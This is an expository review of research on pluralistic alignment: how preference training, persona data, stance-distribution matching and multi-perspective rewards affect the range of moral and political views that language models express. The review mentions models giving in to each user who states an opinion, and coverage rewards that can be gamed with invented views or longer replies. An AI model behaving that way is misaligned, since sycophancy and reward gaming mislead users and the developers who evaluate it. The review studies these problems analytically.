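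Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies from 0 to 1. Training on women's feedback led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' feedback than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' feedback than on Black participants'. The differences were small but consistent across the models.

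These scores don't show that some groups give better feedback, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may apply a standard closer to that of liberal or White raters. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. If the judge's standard does differ, a model could become more emotionally aware by Black participants' standards and still lose points. Two experts agreed with the judge's scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies, but this doesn't show which group's standard those scores reflect. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Agreement on toxicity within groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so training on one group's feedback still pools different opinions.

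The next experiments varied how the ratings entered training. Every version reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Agree or disagree, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
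| One person's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that advantage may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies, few of which had unanimous ratings. But the amount of data probably isn't the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one label per reply and worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

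This is still weak evidence for pluralism. The score measures movement towards one goal, low toxicity, so a model that responded identically to everyone could score very well. The researchers also used deterministic sampling, which can't show a spread of answers. Keeping disagreement in the data apparently helped the models learn a pooled preference, which is different from learning to express the separate preferences behind it.

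The optimiser had a larger effect than the choice of group. When training combined toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. DPO's effectiveness could be a drawback on a contested moral question, because Dierking and colleagues found that stronger DPO made opposing views harder to elicit.

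### Whether variety survives a later preference stage

Developers commonly run preference optimisation after SFT, so even if training on personas succeeds, it might not determine how the final model behaves. No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a model on many personas' moral answers, added a preference stage, and counted the views the model expressed before and after that stage.

The closest evidence comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two ordinary instruction datasets, then applied DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF) or SimPO (a method similar to DPO but without a reference model). At each stage the models wrote five replies to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the replies as supportive,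 neutral or opposed.

SFT largely set the mix of stances. WildChat, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, was 72% neutral on these topics, and training on it raised one Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, was 67% supportive, and training on it raised the same model's supportive share by 15 points. This fits the theory that SFT pulls a model towards its data.

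Bhatia and colleagues describe the later effect of two popular preference datasets as minimal, but their results for one of them, UltraFeedback, show somewhat more movement. The neutral share fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine combinations of three topics and three methods. The supportive share on climate change rose by 27 points under SimPO.

They attribute the general stability to the data, because the preferred and rejected replies usually differed more in style than in stance. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. Training towards support with DPO raised the share of supportive replies on immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO barely changed it at the standard penalty. PLURAL's country-specific DPO pairs also contrast values, so that kind of training should shift a model's stances.

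The formula for the RLHF optimum gives the same pattern. Suppose SFT has produced a perfect 50/30/20 split on the doctor question. If the reward model scores A, B and C replies equally, the split stays the same, however much the style changes. If it scores every B reply just 0.1 higher, perhaps because raters like cautious wording, then at an inverse temperature of 10 the split becomes 33/54/13, and B, the compromise, becomes the most common answer.

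Variety could fall even if the mix of stances stayed stable, because Bhatia and colleagues averaged the stances over all the questions on a topic. A model with a fixed answer to each question could have the same average as one whose answers varied. Studies that sample the same prompt repeatedly give more reason for concern. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) collected ten replies per prompt from OLMo 2 7B at each stage of training and found that variety fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. Its prompts were general requests, so the lost variety may not have been in moral views.

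In Olmo 3, DPO removed more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* attributes this to SFT, after which Think had little variety left to lose. A model that had many views after persona training would have more to lose. One possible precaution is to put the persona stage last. Sorensen and colleagues' SFT on varied data worked well on models that had already been post-trained, but a late stage could also undo some of the benefits of preference training.

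### Rewarding good answers while fixing the shares

Dierking and colleagues' target-share method keeps the preference stage but controls how often each view appears. The developer gives each view a target share, q(s). Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective, while a limit on the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) keeps the model's shares, p(s), close to the targets.

They prove that the constraint changes only how often each perspective appears. Among the replies that express C, for example, the model has the same preferences as under ordinary RLHF, so a clear argument for C keeps its advantage over a rambling one. If ordinary RLHF already satisfies the constraint, nothing changes. Otherwise the best shares lie between those of ordinary RLHF and the target:

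p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

Here β is the inverse temperature, and a smaller η means a stronger pull towards the target. In the earlier example of pooled comparisons, ordinary RLHF at an inverse temperature of 10 gave A about 10% of the time, B 90% and C almost never. With a target of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and η = 1, the shares become about 51% A, 39% B and 10% C. C gets only half its target because its low reward still lowers its share. A smaller η would bring it closer to 20%.

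Estimating the shares separately for every prompt would require a great many samples. The practical method, stance-distribution matching, therefore pools prompts that concern the same dimension. The developer sets a target over a seven-point scale between the two ends. One judge model decides which prompts are relevant, and another scores the trained model's replies on the scale. A running tally of roughly the last 256 scores estimates the current shares. Each reply then earns its ordinary reward plus an amount equal to

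log(target share of its stance) − log(current share of its stance)

A reply with an under-represented stance earns a bonus, while one with an over-represented stance loses points.

Dierking and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In one run, the reward favoured competitive achievement and the target covered attitudes to hierarchy. The default probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the reward favoured freedom to enjoy life and the target covered the individual and the group. The default probability of the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91%, but the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67. Many questions in that run concerned both the rewarded and the target dimensions, so the reward partly worked against the target.

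These results are promising but preliminary. They compare each trained model with its starting point, not with a run that used the same reward but no target. The same judge guided the training and scored the outcome. Steerability after this training remains untested.

Pooling also weakens the link to distributional pluralism. A model could always answer A on the doctor question and always take the opposite side on another question, and the pooled shares could still match the target. Dierking and colleagues call matching pooled shares arguably the more natural aim, since what matters in ordinary use is how often views appear across prompts, but a model that did so could give everyone who asked about the doctor the same answer.

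The tested version also discourages Overton pluralism. Both targets assigned zero weight to the balanced midpoint, so a reply that gave real weight to both sides would lose points. The judge also marked replies as unusable, the lowest-scoring category, if they described when each side applies without addressing the particular situation.

### Who would choose the target

In this method, the developer chooses the target. Dierking and colleagues don't say how to choose it well, and the two targets they tested were symmetrical shapes unrelated to any population's opinions. For the doctor question, a developer could survey the public, patients, doctors or the product's own users, and each group might give a different split. A survey of the whole public would arguably represent the most people, but it could give weight to views based on factual mistakes. A panel of ethicists could remove those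 views, but might also remove reasonable views that are unpopular.

Ali and colleagues ask how developers should balance expert judgement with users' preferences, and argue that technical expertise should serve democratic inclusion rather than replace it. Their subject, toxicity, shows why someone, expert or not, would still need to set limits. People disagree about which replies are toxic, but few would want a chatbot's share of insulting replies to match the share of people who tolerate them. Before setting how often each view should appear, someone has to decide which questions should get a range of answers and which views to include. In stance-distribution matching, much of that decision depends on the judge model that selects the relevant prompts and on whoever writes its instructions.

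Persona-based SFT involves the same choices, but they are less visible. The mix of personas and the way the generator portrays them set a target, even if nobody writes it down. For example, Castricato and colleagues' personas come from American census data, so a developer who used them without reweighting would be choosing the United States as the reference population. When a target is explicit, outsiders can at least dispute its numbers.

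## Training a model to give several views in one answer

Persona data usually attach one view to each reply, so a developer who wants Overton pluralism has to train on replies that present several views, reward such replies, or assemble them at inference time. These replies are easy to confuse with ones that blend the views into a single stance, because both kinds can sound moderate and vary little from sample to sample.

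### Compromise or summary

A compromise answer to the doctor question says that the doctor should tell the patient if she asks but should not force the truth on her. This gives B without mentioning that anyone holds A or C. A summary gives all three views by saying that many people would tell her because it is her life, some would wait until she asks, and others would leave it to the family, who know her best.

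One way to test a reply is to show it to someone who knows nothing about the dispute and ask them to list each course of action that people recommend, with the reason for it. They should find A, B and C in the summary, but only B in the compromise. Many chatbot replies would fail in another way, by saying that honesty, compassion and family all matter and that the right choice depends on the circumstances. The reader would find no recommendation in such a reply, although it uses some of the same words as all three views. A reply that sets out A, B and C and then recommends B passes, so the test doesn't settle whether the model should add a verdict.

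The test is worth repeating after the user has taken a side. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can show a good range of views across a set of responses and still give in to each user who expresses an opinion. For example, a user who says they would want to know the truth should still hear why some families would hide it.

### What ordinary post-training does

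Post-training may already push models towards summaries. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. They sampled five replies per question and measured the fraction of words that pairs of replies shared. On the controversial questions, that fraction was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, so the chat model's replies were more alike, and they were also about 11 times as long.

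GPT-4 then sorted the replies to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base reply was and how much of its content the chat reply covered. Base replies with content that the chat reply lacked tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that a single chat reply contains the useful content that the base model spreads over several replies. They describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

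There is good evidence for a shift, but weaker evidence that no views were lost. GPT-4 might have rated an unpopular opinion as unhelpful, in which case the study would have mistaken the loss of a view for a reduction in noise. The label "both" allows for only two sides. Some questions also have a factual answer, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and presenting both sides does not make the response to those better.

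Later studies measured replies against people's views instead of the base model's samples. A chat model's reply may contain more views than a base model's, but human ratings collected by Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that it still omits most of the views people hold. Mundada and colleagues found that coverage fell when users revealed their beliefs.

### Separate models for separate communities

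*Modular Pluralism* tried to widen the range by giving a large model several smaller ones to consult. Its six "community models" were copies of Mistral 7B, each fine-tuned on a different body of text: left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning material from either news or social media. The large model uses them in three ways:

- **Overton:** every community model comments on the question, and the large model summarises the comments in one reply.
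- **Steerable:** the large model picks the comment that best fits the requested value or group and bases its reply on it.
- **Distributional:** the large model works out its answer probabilities once for each comment. The system then averages them, weighting each community by its share of the population.

When each community has its own model, their views don't compete for probability, as A, B and C do when one model learns all three from the same bare question. Training one model on conservative news and another on progressive posts keeps either view from weakening the other. The views appear together only as text in the large model's prompt. A developer can also add a neglected community by training one more small model, without changing the others. But the large model still writes the final reply and can soften or omit a small model's comment.

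With Llama 2 13B, the method covered 27.8% more of the listed values than the best alternative, and with ChatGPT it covered 50.3% more. Asking those models for diverse perspectives did not reliably help, and often produced a stiff "on one hand, on the other" template. For steering, the largest gain was on political parties, which is unsurprising given the community models' training data.

The distributional results depend on stronger assumptions. Jo points out that weighting the communities correctly helps only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. One of the two distributional tests also used a 50/50 target for every ambiguous moral dilemma, without surveying people to find out how their opinions split.

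The choice of communities matters too. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health dilemmas and survey questions, found that prompting a model for diverse views consistently covered more values than Modular Pluralism did. Modular Pluralism's community models were trained on political news and social media, so they may have little to add on medical questions such as whether a doctor should hide a diagnosis.

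### Rewarding a model for covering several views

Fu and colleagues trained a single small model to do the whole job. They call the result "implicit" Overton pluralism, meaning that the model offers several perspectives when the prompt does not request them. With an "explicit" prompt, the user has to ask for them. Their method has six steps:

1. Start with about 31,000 situations from ValuePrism, a dataset in which a language model wrote the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation and people reviewed them. Rewrite each entry in the form "In the perspective of honesty, …".
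2. Remove duplicates. A small similarity model flags pairs of entries that look alike, and Qwen3 14B judges each pair three times. If it calls them the same at least twice, delete one.
3. Discard situations with only one or two perspectives left. Where three or four remain, have Qwen3 14B write more to make five, and have people check them.
4. Fine-tune another similarity model on 15,328 triplets, each with a perspective, a restatement of it and a different perspective. The model learns to place the first two closer together.
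5. Use SFT on 16,000 examples written by Qwen3 14B to teach the format, which is a list of perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose.
6. Apply GRPO to 12,000 situations, rewarding replies for coverage, uniqueness and format.

A reply earns up to 1.5 points for coverage, the fraction of the reference perspectives that its list matches. It earns up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the fraction of the list that remains after merging items with the same meaning, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

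Suppose the reference set for the doctor question contains A, B, C and two other views. A well-formatted reply that lists A, B and C covers 60% of the set and scores 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7. Adding one of the missing views raises the score to 2.0, while restating A lowers it to 1.5 or less. Adding a view that nobody holds, such as that the doctor should toss a coin, leaves the score at 1.7, because the reward depends on whether an item is distinct, not on whether anyone supports it. The reward therefore favors including a distinct view even when it may not belong in the set.

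Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on held-out situations from the same dataset. A separate model estimated the probability that a reply expressed each reference perspective. The table shows the average probability on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Untrained, implicit prompt | Untrained, explicit prompt | Trained, implicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
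| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | n/a | 34.0 | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 | n/a | 39.2 | n/a |

Modular Pluralism also scored 39.2 with Qwen3 14B writing the summaries, so even the smallest trained model did better than a system of seven larger models. However, the prompts were not quite comparable, because the trained models were told to write a "structured comprehensive analysis", while the untrained models, under the implicit prompt, were told to write a single paragraph.

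The trained models also had an advantage because they had learned to reproduce the kinds of considerations that make up ValuePrism, such as a right to privacy or a duty to contribute. In one sample reply, about playing video games when there is no work to do, a trained model discussed ten perspectives, including a right to game in private. In the doctor's case, a reply of this kind could score well on coverage by mentioning honesty, autonomy and family loyalty, but it would fail the reader test if it didn't say that some people would keep the diagnosis secret.

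### Results on OvertonBench

OvertonBench is a harder test because its viewpoints come from people and its questions come from outside the training data. Fu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in place of the human raters. The original prompt has the judge estimate whether a particular user would feel that the whole reply represents them. They argue that this favours replies that take the user's side, so their modified prompt has the judge check whether the reply contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's.

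The paper reports scores only for the modified prompt, so they are not comparable with the 0.35 to 0.41 from human ratings.

| Model | Untrained, explicit prompt | Trained, implicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.421 | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | n/a |

Training still helped every model, but much less than on the first test. Both trained Qwen2.5 models scored below Modular Pluralism (0.389), and GPT-5.4, given only an instruction, scored highest. Much of the trained models' advantage on the first test probably came from familiarity with its reference perspectives. For a developer with a strong model, asking for several views may work as well as this training, if the instruction can go in every prompt.

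The modified prompt is closer to the reader test, since a compromise that gives only B should not satisfy it for someone who believes A. The original prompt measures whether people accept a reply that includes their opponents' case, which developers also care about. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly by asking 7,434 Americans to rate replies on 20 divisive issues. These included replies by GPT-5.4 that gave one short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

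| GPT-5.4's reply | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Replies that included the other side scored about 0.06 lower in approval than replies that simply agreed with the reader. Fu and colleagues are therefore right that many-sided replies score lower when people rate the whole reply, but the average difference is small. It was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. The study did not test compromise replies, so it cannot show whether people prefer a summary of both sides to a compromise.

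### How robust the training results are

Fu and colleagues repeated the coverage test with two other models as the scorer. For situations with five reference perspectives, the trained Qwen2.5 3B scored 54.6 with the original scorer and 43.1 and 71.6 with the others, so the absolute scores mean little. The comparisons were more consistent. The trained models always beat the same models given an explicit prompt, even when the team translated the prompts into Chinese. Their lead over Modular Pluralism was less reliable. With the stricter scorer and ten reference perspectives, two of the three trained models scored 24.0 and 25.8, slightly below Modular Pluralism's 26.0.

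Coverage also barely changed across three styles of prompt: a friendly request to break down a topic, a request for arguments for and against, and an instruction to explain it thoroughly. But all three invite an overview. If a user writes that her mother is dying and her father wants to hide it, she is asking for advice, and the trained model might answer her differently.

Other experiments show that the score depended heavily on the quality of the reward. With five perspectives, it fell from 54.6 to 42.0 without the fine-tuned similarity model, to 39.4 without the rule that each reference view can match only one item in the list, and to 30.1 without either. The tests didn't measure steerability, so they don't show whether a model trained to survey every view can still argue for one of them.

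### Creating the personas at answer time

A developer can also use personas without training on them. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes EthosAgents, in which DeepSeek-R1 creates six new personas for every question. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role in the situation. One is a utilitarian "Public Health Steward" who wants to reduce harm to the population. A smaller model comments as each persona, and the main model summarises the comments, as in Modular Pluralism.

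The table shows the percentage of listed values that replies covered on VITAL's health scenarios.

| Main model | No added method | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
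| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

EthosAgents beat Modular Pluralism with every model, but Gemma and ChatGPT covered more values without either method. The gain for Qwen2.5 14B is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives its score with EthosAgents as 25.5, which would be lower than its score without it.

Variety among the personas explains only part of the improvement. With Qwen2.5 7B, one persona raised coverage from 32.4% to 38.0%, almost half of the total gain. Three personas raised it to 43.7%, and six to 44.3%. One persona cannot represent several people's views, so some of the benefit must come from giving the main model a detailed comment to work from. Personas with only a name, a core value and a right or duty reached 36.4% coverage, much lower than full personas.

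These results weaken the case for persona training if the only aim is Overton pluralism. A developer can get replies that give several views from a model that was not trained on persona data, and can change the personas without retraining. However, every question then requires six personas, six comments and a summary, whereas a trained model needs only one reply. There seems to be no published comparison of EthosAgents and Fu and colleagues' models on the same test.

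Persona data could still be useful as raw material. A developer could collect 100 persona answers to the doctor question, group those that agree, write one reply that gives each group's view and reasons, and fine-tune the model on that reply. Because every training target would be a summary, cross-entropy training would teach the model to write a summary each time. Fu and colleagues' SFT stage is similar, but starts from lists of values. Summaries built from persona answers would still omit any views that the generator didn't produce.

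### Unsupported views, equal space and length

A model rewarded for listing views may list some that don't belong. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) warns against treating fringe or harmful positions as just another point on a spectrum. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes false balance as making opposing positions appear equally credible despite clear evidence for one, and notes that it arises when writers treat facts like opinions. In the doctor question, whether to respect the family's wishes is a matter of values. But whether bad news shortens patients' lives is a factual question, and a good reply would report the evidence on it instead of giving two sides.

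*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), which tested how three models discuss science with sceptical users, offers some reassurance. None drifted towards false balance, and a Llama model asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often. But those models had no special training to list views. A more direct remedy would be to add a penalty for unsupported items to Fu and colleagues' reward, using Wu and Bodhwani's proposed validity measure. The reference set would have to be fairly complete, or the penalty would also fall on real views missing from it. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a benchmark can only measure coverage of the views that its data collection made visible, so it matters whose views were collected.

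Critics can also object that a summary gives equal space to views with unequal support. If three views each get a paragraph, a reader may assume that the public is evenly divided among them. Some participants in Stray and colleagues' study complained of false balance, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". But such reactions were uncommon. Very low ratings made up 4% of ratings for balanced replies, compared with 7% for default replies and 14% for one-sided ones.

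Giving each view equal space is also defensible when the reader has to make a decision, because a view's popularity is weak evidence of how strong its arguments are. The simplest solution is to explain each view in enough detail for it to make sense and to state how many people hold it, if a survey has measured this. Stance-distribution matching would not help here, since it controls how often views appear across replies, not how much space each gets within one reply.

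The third worry is length, because a longer reply has more chances to match a reference view. Stray and colleagues object that OvertonBench's score always improves as a reply adds perspectives, even if the reply becomes harder to read. This is true of the score's definition but less true of the human ratings, which participants could lower if their view was hard to find in the reply. Length is a more serious problem for automatic rewards. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, replies kept getting longer during training while coverage stayed about the same.

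Length levelled off with the uniqueness reward. The trained models' summaries averaged 314 to 349 tokens, not counting the list that the models write first, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism and 897 for GPT-OSS. The safeguard depends on recognising when two items express the same view, but models overcounted in *PERSPECTRA* because they split one opinion into several. "The patient has a right to know" and "doctors should be honest" could count as two perspectives on the doctor question, although both are reasons for A.
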